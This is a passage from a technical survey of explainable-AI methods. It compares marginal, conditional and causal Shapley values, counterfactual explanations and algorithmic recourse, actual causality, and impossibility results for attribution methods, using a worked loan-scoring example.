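- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The replacements come from all cases, whatever the known values are.
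- **Causal:** v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The replacements are the values that the missing features would take if someone intervened in the world and gave people the known values.

Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" because it corresponds to typing new numbers into the program. Sarpong and Commey point out that the conditional and marginal rules agree only when the features are independent.

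### An input the program never uses

Janzing and colleagues support the marginal rule with a program that takes two binary inputs and returns the first, f = x1. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time.

| Known inputs | Average output, conditional rule | Average output, marginal rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | x1, because the inputs are equal | 1/2 |
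| Both | x1 | x1 |

The second input can come first or last, so its score is the average of two changes. Under the conditional rule this is

½·(x1 − ½) + ½·(x1 − x1) = x1/2 − 1/4

The unused input therefore scores 1/4 when both inputs are 1, and −1/4 when both are 0. Under the marginal rule its score is ½·(½ − ½) + ½·(x1 − x1) = 0.

The conditional result satisfies the dummy axiom, which gives 0 to a feature that changes nothing, because the axiom applies to v, and under the conditional rule v changes when x2 becomes known. Janzing and colleagues reply that people want the axiom to hold for the program itself.

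They also ran experiments with linear models, including 1,000 runs on smartphone sensor data, and found much smaller errors under the marginal rule. They defined the correct score of feature j as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The marginal rule gives exactly this score for a linear model, so the experiments mostly add little to the argument.

### Four sets of scores for one applicant

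The lender's formula is f = 4·X2, and the applicant has income 2 and savings 3. With no features known, the average score is 0. With savings known, it is 12, whether or not income is known too. The rules disagree only about k, the average score when income alone is known. Averaging over the two orders gives

income: ½·(k − 0) + ½·(12 − 12) = k/2

savings: ½·(12 − 0) + ½·(12 − k) = 12 − k/2

Under the marginal rule, the savings values come from all applicants and average 0, so k = 0. Under the conditional rule, k is 4, the average score of people with income 2. Under the causal rule, k is the average score if everyone's income were set to 2. That average is 4 if income causes savings and 0 if family wealth causes both.

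An *asymmetric* Shapley value uses only some of the orders, usually those in which causes come before their effects. If income comes first, income gets k and savings get 12 − k.

| Rule | Scores (income, savings) if income causes savings | Scores if family wealth causes both | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 12 | 0, 12 | What do the numbers on the form do to the score? |
| Symmetric conditional | 2, 10 | 2, 10 | How much does learning each value change the expected score? |
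| Symmetric causal | 2, 10 | 0, 12 | How much does setting each real feature change the expected score, averaged over both orders? |
| Asymmetric causal, income first | 4, 8 | 0, 12 | How much comes from income, and how much do savings add to that? |

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, derive the same patterns for any formula that multiplies the second feature by a constant.

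The conditional scores can also be read as an average over two opposite causal assumptions. If income causes savings, the asymmetric causal scores are 4 and 8. If savings cause income, they are 0 and 12. Averaging the two pairs gives the conditional scores, 2 and 10. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, proves that this holds for any model with two features, and concludes that the conditional rule treats correlation as causation in both directions at once. The objection is fair if someone reads the scores as causal effects, but the scores can still describe what can be learned about the model's output from each feature's value.

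### Giving credit to root causes

Heskes and colleagues object that marginal scores include only direct effects. A gene that raises the risk of a disease through several measured symptoms would get a score of zero if the model used only the symptoms.

They compared the rules on a model that predicted daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal scores gave nearly the same explanation for both predictions, with almost all the credit going to temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal scores, which allowed the season to affect the weather, divided the credit between season and temperature and gave different explanations for the two days. Asymmetric scores gave most of the credit to the season.

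Heskes and colleagues consider the symmetric causal explanation the most natural, partly because psychologists have found that people compare events with what is normal. The bike data contain no correct scores to check this judgment against. They leave it to future studies to test whether such explanations meet users' needs.

Describing causal Shapley values as measuring total effects can mislead. If income causes savings, setting this applicant's income raises the expected score by 4, which is the total effect, while changing only the income entry on the form leaves the score unchanged. The symmetric causal Shapley value for income is 2, the average of these two effects.

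The asymmetric version avoids this averaging. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) proposed it because the symmetry axiom forces features with identical information to share credit equally, even if one causes the other. The method needs only a partial order of causes. Users can also reverse the order to favour immediate causes, which would give savings all 12 points in the lender example.

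They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features, such as education and occupation. Sex had a fairly small score under the symmetric method but the largest under the asymmetric one, which attributed roughly 3% of the model's accuracy to it. That share is substantial because the network was right 85% of the time, and always guessing the more common answer would have been right 76% of the time.

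Frye and colleagues use the conditional rule, so a hidden common cause can still distort their scores. If family wealth explains both income and savings, their method gives income 2 points when neither feature comes first, and 4 if someone wrongly puts income first. The causal rule gives 0 in both cases. The package *shapr* (2025) offers both methods. For the causal one, users must specify which groups of features come first and whether hidden confounding explains the correlations within each group.

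Asymmetric scores also depend on arrows that represent no causal effect. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. Knowing only one input does not change the average output. When the output is 1, each input gets a score of 1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second changes the asymmetric scores to 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, although the data and the model are the same.

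### Inputs that cannot exist

The marginal rule avoids causal assumptions about the world, but it can combine values that never occur together. Frye and colleagues found that, on census data, it could produce a record of someone who was both "never married" and a "husband". Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. Replacing the third feature at random almost always breaks this relationship, so the explanation depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data.

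A change to Janzing and colleagues' example shows how seriously an input that never occurs can affect the marginal scores. Suppose the program returns 10 for that input, (1, 0), and still returns x1 for every other input. At (1, 1), the marginal rule now gives an average output of ½·10 + ½·1 = 5.5 when only the first input is known. The marginal scores change from 1/2 and 0 to 2.75 and −2.25, even though the program's output is the same as before for every input that occurs. The conditional scores stay at 1/4 each.

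People can exploit this weakness. Kumar and colleagues describe research in which a model discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so its explanations looked fair.

Yet Kumar and colleagues do not recommend the conditional rule either, and call the choice a "catch-22". With d features, exact conditional scores can require 2^d different distributions. The scores also depend on which features someone decides to list. Suppose that the lender's form contains savings twice. Conditional scores for income, savings and the copy are

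4/3, 16/3, 16/3

Income's attribution falls from 2 to 1.33, and the two savings fields together get 10.67 instead of 10. An auditor could therefore make income look less important by adding a redundant column.

The marginal rule has the opposite problem with copies. It gives all 12 points to one savings field if the program uses only that field, but 6 to each field if the program averages the two copies. This difference is useful to an engineer who wants to know which field the program reads, but for someone who only cares about the applicants, it reflects an arbitrary choice in how the program was written.

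Rozenfeld considers impossible inputs a practical problem that people can often reduce, but considers the conditional rule flawed in principle. This is convincing for the lender's linear formula, which applies the same weights to unusual combinations as to any others. But a flexible model that has learned nothing about such combinations could return almost anything for them, and its marginal scores would then accurately describe behaviour that may never matter.

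The marginal rule is still popular and is now the default in TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws each missing feature separately, which produces impossible combinations even more often. These ratings don't measure whether the explanations were correct.

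### A large breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

The choice of rule matters in a different way when researchers use attribution to study the world instead of a program. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise. Breakfasts average 60 units of carbohydrate, and 15% of patients have diabetes.

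Under these assumptions, about 37% of patients with a reading of 135 have diabetes. The share is 66% among those who ate 60 units of carbohydrate but 28% among those who ate 70, because a larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading. For a patient who ate 70 units, conventional Shapley values for the probability of diabetes are 0.176 for glucose and −0.044 for breakfast. Someone could wrongly conclude from the negative value that one large breakfast protects against diabetes.

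Glucose is a collider here, so its two causes, breakfast and diabetes, become correlated among patients with the same reading. Martin and Haufe prevent this by intervening on the other features, S, while still only observing the feature they want to score:

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

If someone sets the glucose level artificially, it no longer depends on diabetes or breakfast. Knowing what the patient ate then gives no information about diabetes, so breakfast scores 0. Glucose keeps its score of 0.176. This removes the misleading breakfast score, but the method is no longer complete, because the scores don't add up to the 0.132 change in probability.

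In one test, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 linear causal models with eight features each and measured how a second feature altered the apparent importance of the first. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often changed that importance greatly, but intervening on it made almost no difference. In another simulation, conventional Shapley values made a high body-mass index look protective against diabetes, and the new method reversed this.

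Martin and Haufe also studied real data on eight proteins with a known causal graph. Conventional scores gave one protein, PKC, a mixed or negative association with the target protein, although PKC on its own had a slightly positive one. The new scores kept the positive association. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, since Martin and Haufe show that a feature's importance on its own can miss interactions. The method also requires a causal graph without hidden confounders, and two fitted models for every feature and every set of other features.

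The negative score for breakfast may be correct as a description of the model. A good diabetes model should lower its estimate when someone enters a larger breakfast with the same glucose reading. A developer would want to know that the model does this, but a doctor should not take it to mean that eating a larger breakfast protects against diabetes.

### Attributing a prediction to arrows

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, keep the causal graph but assign credit to its arrows instead of its features. They object that asymmetric Shapley values put a cause before its effects in every order, so the cause never gets credit for what it and an effect contribute jointly.

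If income causes savings, the lender's graph can have three arrows: income → savings, income → score and savings → score. Intervening on an arrow fixes the value that passes along it and leaves the other arrows unchanged. Interventions on arrows into a feature must come before interventions on arrows out of it. Passing the applicant's income of 2 to savings raises the expected score from 0 to 4. Passing it directly to the score adds nothing, and passing savings of 3 to the score adds the remaining 8. A feature's attribution is the total for its outgoing arrows, so income gets 4 and savings get 8.

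These scores are the same as the asymmetric causal scores. The methods differ when a model combines features in ways that a sum cannot express. In the model that returns 1 when exactly one input is 1, the arrow of zero strength changes the scores from 1/4 each to 1/6 and 1/3, instead of to 0 and 1/2. Edge intervention therefore reduces the problem that Heskes and colleagues found but does not remove it.

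Sun and colleagues compared five methods on simulated data, census data and data on the wages of young men. The table shows each method's average error for a neural network, measured against benchmark scores.

| Data | Edge intervention | Marginal | Conditional | Symmetric causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 6.84 | 19.80 | 31.02 | 58.75 | 78.92 |
| Census | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
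| Wages | 0.08 | 0.27 | 2.44 | 0.52 | 1.76 |

Edge intervention was also closest to the benchmark with a tree-based model. But the researchers made the benchmark by splitting each cause into copies, each with one outgoing arrow, and computing asymmetric causal scores for the copies. On a graph like that, scoring features is the same as scoring arrows. The results show that the method is consistent and that its sampling works reasonably well, but not that people should prefer its way of dividing credit.

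### What a score of zero means

Some of the confusion comes from the word "irrelevant". In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) propose that researchers define exactly what it means for a feature to be irrelevant before they choose a method. Whether income is irrelevant in the lending example depends on which of their main definitions one uses.

| Meaning of "irrelevant" | Is income irrelevant to the score? |
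|---|---|
| The formula does not depend on the feature | Yes |
| The feature is statistically independent of the score | No, because people with higher incomes score higher on average |
| The feature adds no information once the others are known | Yes |
| The best possible predictions are no worse without the feature | Yes |
| Intervening on the feature does not change the score | No if income causes savings; yes if family wealth causes both |

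They also prove that some of these definitions agree under certain conditions. For example, if an experimenter assigns a feature at random, statistical independence means the feature has no causal effect.

A Shapley value of 0 is weaker evidence of irrelevance than it looks. A feature that contributes nothing in any combination gets 0, but a feature can also get 0 because its contributions cancel. Suppose that the lender's formula is f = 4·X2 − X1 and that income causes savings. Setting income to 2 raises the expected score by 4 − 2 = 2 if savings are still free to change, and lowers it by 2 if savings are already fixed. The symmetric causal score for income is therefore

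½·2 + ½·(−2) = 0

Yet a better-paid job would raise people's scores on average, while increasing only the number in the income field would lower them. Raskutti and colleagues know of no evidence on how often such effects cancel in practice.

They tested a range of importance methods on ten kinds of simulated data, each with 18 features, of which 12 were pure noise. They generated each kind seven times at each of three sizes, from 50 to 5,000 records. In one kind, features formed chains in which each caused the next, and only the last directly affected the outcome. SAGE, a Shapley method that measures contributions to accuracy, gave more importance to the earlier features than any other method did. This is an error if the question is whether a prediction needs those features when the last one is available, but not if the question is what causes the outcome.

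A newer method, MinShap, replaces a feature's average contribution with its smallest one. It correctly gave the earlier features in the chains no extra credit for prediction. But when the outcome depended only on combinations of features, it gave every feature 0, because each one contributes nothing when the feature it combines with is missing. No single summary of the contributions worked well for every meaning of importance.

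### How much of the dispute remains

Janzing and colleagues and Heskes and colleagues disagree mostly because they ask different questions. Heskes and colleagues accept that the marginal rule follows if the aim is to explain the algorithm, and Frye and colleagues also say their aim is different. The marginal rule is appropriate for auditing the lender's program. Studying how income leads to loan decisions requires the causal rule, and therefore a causal graph.

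The conditional rule is harder to defend as an explanation of either. It credits income with 2 points even when a raise would change nobody's savings and the program ignores income. Kumar and colleagues mention a better use, detecting when one feature acts as a proxy for another, as when a lender uses neighbourhood in place of race. Even then, a simpler statistic may be clearer. The average score of 4 among applicants with income 2 already shows that the score is related to income.

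Even if everyone asked the same question and trusted the same graph, they would still disagree about the order in which to add features. If income causes savings, income can get 2 points or 4, depending on whether the average includes orders that add savings before income. The choice depends on how much credit a root cause deserves, and more data couldn't settle it because both numbers come from the same predictions about what would happen.

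Impossible inputs are a separate problem. To measure it, researchers could train several models that perform equally well on real cases and compare their marginal scores for the same applicants. Large differences would show that the scores depend on details of the models that ordinary data do not determine.

The lender could avoid the problem of order by not dividing the 12 points. It could report that having an income of 2 instead of 0 raises the expected score by 4 if income causes savings, and that changing the income on the form from 0 to 2 raises it by 0. These figures measure the effects of two specific changes, and they don't have to add up to 12 with the figure for savings.

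## Whether a counterfactual explanation tells a person what to change

A rejected loan applicant may care more about what to change than about how much each feature contributed to the score. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them, and learn what to change to get a different result. Most of the criticism concerns the last of these aims, because a counterfactual describes an application that the lender would approve without specifying what the applicant should do to get there.

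### Finding the nearest approved application

Wachter and colleagues look for the input x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real input, y′ is the score the person needs, and d is the distance between the two inputs. The search uses larger and larger values of λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k varies between people. This distance favours changing only a few features, which keeps the explanation short. For the lender, y′ is 16 and the search raises savings from 3 to 4.

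A different distance can give a very different answer. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, and asked what changes would give each of five students an average prediction. For a student with a grade-point average of 2.7, plain squared distance gave a grade-point average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum. With the distance above, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9.

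For both black students in the group, the nearest input also changed their race to white. This shows that the model's predictions depended on race, which could help a student contest a prediction, but no student could follow the change of race as advice.

Several inputs can also be equally near. Suppose another lender uses the formula f = 4·X1 + 4·X2 and requires a score of 24. An applicant who scores 20 could reach 24 with one more unit of income, one more of savings, or any split of one unit between the two. If income and savings vary equally between people, all these inputs are the same distance away. Minimising squared distance would give an equal split, but only because that measure favours spreading a change over several features. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) uses a cost function to rank the possible answers, but someone still has to decide how hard each change is for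 a particular person. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which at least lets them choose.

Wachter and colleagues also explain why they use no causal model. Their explanations can help find errors in the data. If the lender recorded savings of 3 for someone who had 4, the explanation would show that correcting the mistake reverses the decision. Correcting one field does not change the others, so the applicant doesn't need to know what causes people to have savings. They add that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public.

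### Taking downstream effects into account

People who want to act on an explanation do need to know what else their actions will change. Karimi and colleagues therefore search for actions instead of inputs. They call the task algorithmic recourse, and their version of it is to

minimise cost(A), provided that the model approves x_A

where A is a set of interventions on the person's real features and x_A contains the features that result, which the three-step counterfactual computation gives. When background terms are simply added on, as U is, any feature that the person does not set directly becomes

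new value = old value + g(new causes) − g(old causes)

where g is the part of the feature's equation that depends on its causes. If the applicant's income rises from 2 to 4, savings become 3 + 0.5·4 − 0.5·2 = 4, and the lender approves the loan. If family wealth causes both, income does not appear in g, so savings stay at 3 and the lender still refuses. Adding 1 directly to savings works in either case.

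Even if income causes savings, the best advice depends on how much effort each change takes. Karimi and colleagues' method recommends a better-paid job only if a unit of income takes less than half as much effort as a unit of savings. Otherwise, it recommends the same change as the search for the nearest input.

The two methods disagree in one of Karimi and colleagues' examples, which uses the same rule as Beckers's bank, that salary plus five times savings must reach $225,000. One applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The nearest approved input has $5,000 more in savings. Changing only the salary field would require an extra $25,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, and 85,000 + 5·28,000 = 225,000. By the researchers' measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to savings.

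Following a counterfactual explanation can also fail because changing one feature may change others. A model of rice yields might predict a better harvest at a higher altitude if nothing else changed, but temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres, so moving the paddy uphill might not improve the prediction. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing the features that differ in the nearest input with the desired prediction is guaranteed to produce that input only if those features don't affect any others.

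A causal model also separates features that people cannot change, such as race, from those they can change only indirectly, such as a credit score. A search over inputs might suggest raising a credit score without showing how. If the researcher instead marks the credit score as fixed, the search misses the ways of raising it.

### Costs and success rates

Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice on a German credit dataset. The model classed a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. The nearest approved input was the same man six years older. The causal method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, this took 42% less effort than waiting six years.

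Across 50 rejected people, the nearest-input advice required changes that were on average 39% larger than the causal method's when the lender's model was a logistic regression, and 65% larger when it was a decision tree. The direction of this result was certain in advance, because the causal method considers every action the other method does and more, so it never recommends a larger change if the causal model is right. Karimi and colleagues measured the size of each change relative to the feature's range, so the comparison cannot show how much effort real applicants would save.

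In later experiments, Karimi and colleagues tested causal advice when the equations are wrong, using simulated loan applications with seven variables, including education, income and savings. Every method was given the causal graph, but all except the first in the table had to estimate the equations or effects from data. "Success" means the model approved the applicant after the simulated action, and "cost" is the size of the change as a percentage of the feature's range.

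| Basis for the advice | Logistic regression: success | Cost | Random forest: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 15.2 |
| Fitted linear equations | 19% | 15.4 | 94% | 15.6 |
| Fitted curved equations | 41% | 15.6 | 92% | 15.1 |
| Average over many possible equations | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 16.3 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 | 100% | 17.9 |

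The fitted equations probably failed so often with the logistic regression because the action requiring the least change moves a person only just past the cutoff, where a small error can mean another refusal. The last two methods include a safety margin, so they are more reliable but require larger changes.

Karimi and colleagues left nearest-input advice out of the table because they could not say whether a person's other features should change after the person acts, or how much effort to assign to holding them fixed. Their results therefore show that bad causal advice can fail most of the time, but not whether it fails more often than non-causal advice.

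*RecourseBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, avoids the problem by not modelling what happens when a person acts on the advice. It counts advice as successful if the changed input gets the desired label, and measures the effort required by the distance between the original and changed inputs. By this standard, raising the applicant's income to 4 fails, even if a real raise would get them the loan. For a dataset on reoffending, the benchmark treats age, race and sex as fixed but allows changes to criminal history, so a method could succeed by recommending that a person have fewer past offences.

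Causal advice can also fail because circumstances change before the next application. Suppose the applicant gets the raise but spends part of an inheritance, which lowers U from 2 to 1.5. Savings are then 0.5·4 + 1.5 = 3.5, and the score is only 14. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) allows for such variation, and can estimate the effects of advice partly from data on people who acted on it.

### Getting approved and becoming a better borrower

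Karimi and colleagues mention borrowing from family as one way to increase a bank balance. If the applicant borrowed one unit from a relative, the lender's score would reach 16, but the applicant would also have a new debt and would be no more likely to repay the lender, perhaps less.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call the first result acceptance and the second improvement. They imagine a hospital that uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid, partly from their symptoms. Cough drops might change the prediction without affecting the infection, while vaccination lowers the real risk. Both the nearest-input search and Karimi and colleagues' method can recommend cough drops, because both aim only to change the model's output. Improvement-focused recourse looks for the cheapest action A for which

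P(Y = 1 | do(A), x) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 is the good outcome in the world and γ is the required probability. This needs a causal model that includes the outcome as well as the inputs.

Improvement usually leads to acceptance if the lender's model can detect it. König and colleagues prove that, for suitable models with a cutoff of t, a change that brings improvement with probability γ leads to acceptance with probability at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this lower bound is 0.9.

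They tested all three kinds of advice on four simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. In the three datasets where people could change the prediction without changing the outcome, the two acceptance-focused methods almost never improved the outcome. In one of these, a model predicted programming skill from features such as university degrees and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The acceptance-focused methods recommended only polishing the GitHub profile, while the improvement-focused method recommended a degree or more experience.

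The GitHub advice took less effort to follow, and the original model usually accepted people who followed it. But other models with similar accuracy, trained on the same data, were unlikely to accept them. Those models accepted people who had followed the improvement-focused advice almost as often as the original model did. These results assume correct causal knowledge, which König and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available. A lender could promise to keep accepting people who followed its advice even after replacing its model, but they point out that the lender would then have to misclassify people.

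Advice can stop working because people follow it. Suppose a lender approves groups in which at least 70% repay, and 80 of the 100 applicants with savings of 4 would repay. The lender tells 100 refused applicants, half of whom would repay, to reach savings of 4, and they all borrow the difference from relatives. Now only 130 of the 200 people with savings of 4, or 65%, would repay. If the lender refits its model, it will refuse all of them, including those who saved the money themselves.

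In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) find that advice can invalidate itself if it changes effects of the outcome, such as GitHub activity when the outcome is skill, or if such effects influence which action it recommends. They therefore favour recommending only actions that change causes of the outcome. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) goes further by designing the model and the advice together, and reports better predictions and less incentive for gaming.

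### What caused one decision

Karimi treats "How can I change my loan rejection?" as a question about a single decision and connects such questions to the theory of actual causality. This theory concerns the causes of particular events. The simplest test for an actual cause is whether the event would have happened without it. This "but-for" test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own.

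Suppose a lender requires income and savings of at least 4 each, and refuses an applicant with income 2 and savings 3. Changing only the income field or only the savings field to 4 would not reverse the refusal, so by the but-for test, neither low income nor low savings caused it.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed definitions that deal with such cases by testing a feature under other conditions. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, uses a version that allows further changes, as long as those changes do not reverse the decision by themselves. With savings changed to 4, the lender still refuses, but changing income to 4 as well now leads to approval. Low income is therefore an actual cause of the refusal, and so is low savings. A cause's responsibility is

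1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of further changes needed. Here k is 1, so each feature has a responsibility of 1/2. For the original lender, savings have a responsibility of 1, because changing them is enough, and income has 0.

Halpern's later definition allows the analyst to hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, so the cause of the refusal is income and savings together. Both definitions imply that the applicant has to change both fields.

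In practice, the applicant may still need to take only one action. If income causes savings, raising income to 4 also raises savings to 4 and meets both requirements. In a causal model that includes this link, low income passes the but-for test and has a responsibility of 1.

Holding a variable fixed matters most when one cause prevents another from operating. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks men's credit and rejects all women without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused a loan. As a man she would have failed the credit check, and as a woman with good credit she would still have been refused, so the but-for test again finds no single cause. But Alice did not fail a check, and if the analyst holds that fact fixed and changes her gender, the bank approves the loan. No fact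 can be held fixed so that changing her credit reverses the refusal, so her gender was the actual cause.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl's probabilities of causation measure how often a factor makes the difference. For a cause C with actual value c and alternative c′, and an outcome y, they are

necessity: P(Y would not have been y under do(C = c′) | C = c, Y = y)

sufficiency: P(Y would have been y under do(C = c) | C = c′, Y ≠ y)

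The lender in the earlier example requires both adequate savings and adequate income. Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants with low savings also have low income. The lender refuses all 100. If changing their savings would not affect their income, the lender would have approved 40 of them had their savings been adequate, so the probability that low savings were necessary for refusal is 0.4. The probability that low savings were sufficient for refusal is 1, because everyone the lender approved would have been refused with low savings. For an applicant also known to have low income, the probability of necessity falls to 0.

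Urbaniak and colleagues argue that these probabilities can identify the wrong cause. In a second version of their example, the bank checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men. It still refuses 10% of women who pass and accepts 5% of men who fail. For Alice, the probability of necessity is 0.2·0.9 = 0.18 for bad credit and 0.9·0.05 = 0.045 for her gender. Bad credit has the higher probability even though the bank never checked Alice's credit.

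Part of this problem arises because the calculation leaves out the known fact that the bank did not check Alice. If it also conditions on that fact, the probability for credit falls to 0, because better credit would not have caused a check. The probability for gender stays between about 0.04 and 0.05.

The figure of 0.18 is still useful as advice because it is Alice's chance of getting a loan if she improves her credit and reapplies under the same rules. Improving her credit may therefore be her best plan, even though her gender was the reason for the refusal. Under the bank's original policy, better credit would not help, and her only useful response would be to contest the decision.

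### The cost of computing an explanation

Finding a nearest input is comparatively easy. Wachter and colleagues report that any optimiser that could train their models worked about equally well for the search. Finding actual causes is much harder because the search has to consider combinations of variables. Bertossi notes that computing responsibility is intractable even when every feature has only two values.

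Under Halpern's later definition, each variable can be part of the suspected cause, held fixed, or neither. With 17 variables, this gives up to 3¹⁷ (about 129 million) combinations. In tests by Urbaniak and colleagues on inexpensive hardware, an exact search hit the 60-minute limit at 17 variables.

An alternative, probabilistic causal impact, samples combinations at random and averages the results. It handled between roughly 73 and 145 variables before running out of time, and was still right 85% of the time with 89 variables. The benchmark suited this method because holding a few variables fixed was usually enough to reveal a cause. If only one rare combination reveals the cause, sampling can miss it or take as long as an exact search. The method also needs a causal model that can simulate counterfactuals, so faster computation does not help a lender that doesn't know whether income causes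 savings.

### When the nearest change is good enough

The nearest input is enough for checking an application for errors, since correcting one field leaves the others unchanged. It can also help someone contest a decision, as when it exposed the law school model's use of race. König and colleagues favour advice focused on improvement, but still recommend showing other explanations to people who want to object to a decision.

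A counterfactual explanation is reliable advice for the current model if the person can make the recommended change without affecting other inputs. The lender can safely tell the applicant that savings of 4 would be enough if their income stays at 2 or the model continues not to use income. The lender does not need to know whether income causes savings to give this advice, but would need to know before recommending a better-paid job. To judge whether the advice will still work under a new model, the lender also has to know whether raising savings in the recommended way makes people more likely to repay.

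A randomised trial could show how much these differences matter. A lender could give some refused applicants the nearest approved input and others causal advice, then record what they did, how much effort it took, whether the model in use when they reapplied approved them, and whether they repaid. If the groups did equally well, the lender would have little reason to build a causal model for its advice. If the first group was approved as often but repaid less, the lender would need advice that targets repayment, which a causal model of only the lending model's inputs would not provide.

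## Whether explanations predict what the model does when its input changes

"Savings of 4 would be enough" is a prediction about the lender's model, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Readers can test other kinds of explanation the same way. They use an explanation of one output to predict how that output will change if a feature or concept changes, then compare the prediction with what the model does.

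If the reader knows that the lender's formula is linear, attributions of 12 to savings and 0 to income are enough to predict how its output changes with its inputs, because the reader can work out that each unit of savings adds 4 points. Without that knowledge, an attribution of 12 is compatible with almost any behaviour for inputs near the applicant's.

### An impossibility theorem for SHAP and integrated gradients

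Suppose three models use only savings, and their scores follow straight lines between the points in this table. The baseline is the average applicant, with savings of 0.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | Score at 3 | Score at 4 | Attribution to savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| C | 12 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 0 |

Completeness means that the attribution to savings must equal f(3) − f(0). Savings therefore get 12 points in both models A and B, although one more unit of savings raises the score in A and lowers it in B. Models A and C behave identically when savings are between 2 and 4, yet savings get 12 points in A and none in C.

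*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that every complete and linear method has this problem. A method is "linear" here if, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the same attribution it would give for that feature's function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them.

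The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the reader cares about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to include any behaviour in question inside that range, continued by straight lines outside it. ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions, satisfy this second assumption if they are large enough.

Like the table, the proof starts with any behaviour inside the range, then changes the function outside it until its average over the baseline produces any desired attribution. For several features, the proof uses a model that depends on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to one dimension. In Bilodeau and colleagues' figure, the input is 0.1, the baseline is uniform from −1 to 1, and the range extends 0.2 on either side of the input. Curves that are identical throughout this range have SHAP values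 of 0 and 1.

Now imagine a reader who sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the score rises or falls with savings. Specificity is the reader's chance of being right about a rising model, and sensitivity is the chance of being right about a falling one, each measured on the model where the reader does worst. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already reaches 1, with a half for each.

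This result concerns the worst case. It doesn't show whether training tends to produce models like A and seldom models like B, and it doesn't apply to a reader who knows that the model is simple. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study averages over very simple models. For example, if f = a·x² − x and the baseline is −0.8 half the time and 0.8 the other half, then at x = 1 the attribution is 0.36·a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, the two have opposite signs about 31% of the time. For a family of such models, Bilodeau and colleagues put the figure between 25% and 50%. The figure depends heavily on the baseline, though. With a single baseline point at 0.8, the signs in the example would disagree only about 2% of the time.

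### Tests on trained networks

The researchers then looked at real networks, using five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. To see how a network responded to a change in one feature, they made 20 copies of an example, moved that feature in each copy by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran every copy through the network.

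They gave the simulated reader two tasks. For recourse, it had to judge whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. For spurious features, it had to judge whether changing the feature moved the output further than 80% of such changes do. It answered "yes" when the attribution (or its size, in the second task) exceeded a threshold. They tried 40 thresholds.

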